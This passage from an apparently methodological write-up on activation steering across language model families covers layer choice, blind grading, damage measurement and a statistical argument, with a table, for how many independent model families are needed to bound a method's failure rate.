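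- **A middle layer.** The researchers should choose the best layer for each model, using separate prompts, because the same function can develop at different depths. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random seed. They learned to interpret ambiguous words in very similar ways over the course of training, but the important attention heads were in different layers.

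The study should judge the target behaviour on complete answers, since steering can change the first word without changing the rest. It should also measure damage, using prediction error on ordinary text and accuracy on questions that the model answered correctly without steering. Grading should be blind to which answers came from steered models. In Kazei, for example, a second model regraded the steered answers blind, with similar results.

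If steering at the output head does no better than the plain logit bias in any family, the families share a functional intervention point only for changing word probabilities. If it does better than the logit bias but worse than steering at a middle layer with the same level of damage, the output head is a common intervention point but not the best one.

### How many families are enough?

A few successes say surprisingly little about how often a method would fail elsewhere. Suppose it fails in a proportion *p* of all families. The chance that it works in all of *n* independently sampled families is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

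$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a method works in all three families tested, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate across families is 63 per cent, because the cube root of 0.05 is 0.37. A method that failed in 63 per cent of families would still work in all three about one time in 20.

| Families tested, with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
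|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

For larger samples, 3 divided by *n* is a good approximation. Kazei used this "rule of three" when a second grader agreed with the first on all 30 sampled answers, so the two probably disagree on at most 10 per cent of answers.

Showing that a method works in at least 90 per cent of families would take 29 families with no failures. With 14 families, the number in Da Silva and colleagues' study, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 19 to 30 per cent.

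The calculation also assumes that the families are independent, and many are not. Ruscio and Thompson tested 13 models from only three families. If a method worked in all 13, the bound would be 21 per cent counting by model but 63 per cent counting by family. Mistral 7B's architecture also closely follows Llama's, so for questions about design there may be fewer than three independent cases.

Suppose that ten of 14 families copy Llama's design and the other four have designs of their own. If the design alone determines whether the method works, it will work on all ten copies or on none of them. That leaves only five independent results, and the bound is 45 per cent instead of 19. Lists of supported architectures can be misleading for the same reason. Of the 26 model classes that nnterp's documentation lists as working, four are versions of Gemma and four are versions of Qwen.

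Whether two model families count as independent evidence depends on the claim. Two families with the same architecture count as little more than one case when the claim is about shared structure, but they can still provide separate evidence about learned directions if their training data differ. That evidence is weaker if both trained on much the same web text, or if one trained on the other's outputs.

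Current open models may not include 29 independent families, so counting successes alone may not be enough to establish a 90 per cent success rate for functional sharing. Researchers can test for structural sharing without generalising from a sample, because they can run the reconstruction check on every model in a list.
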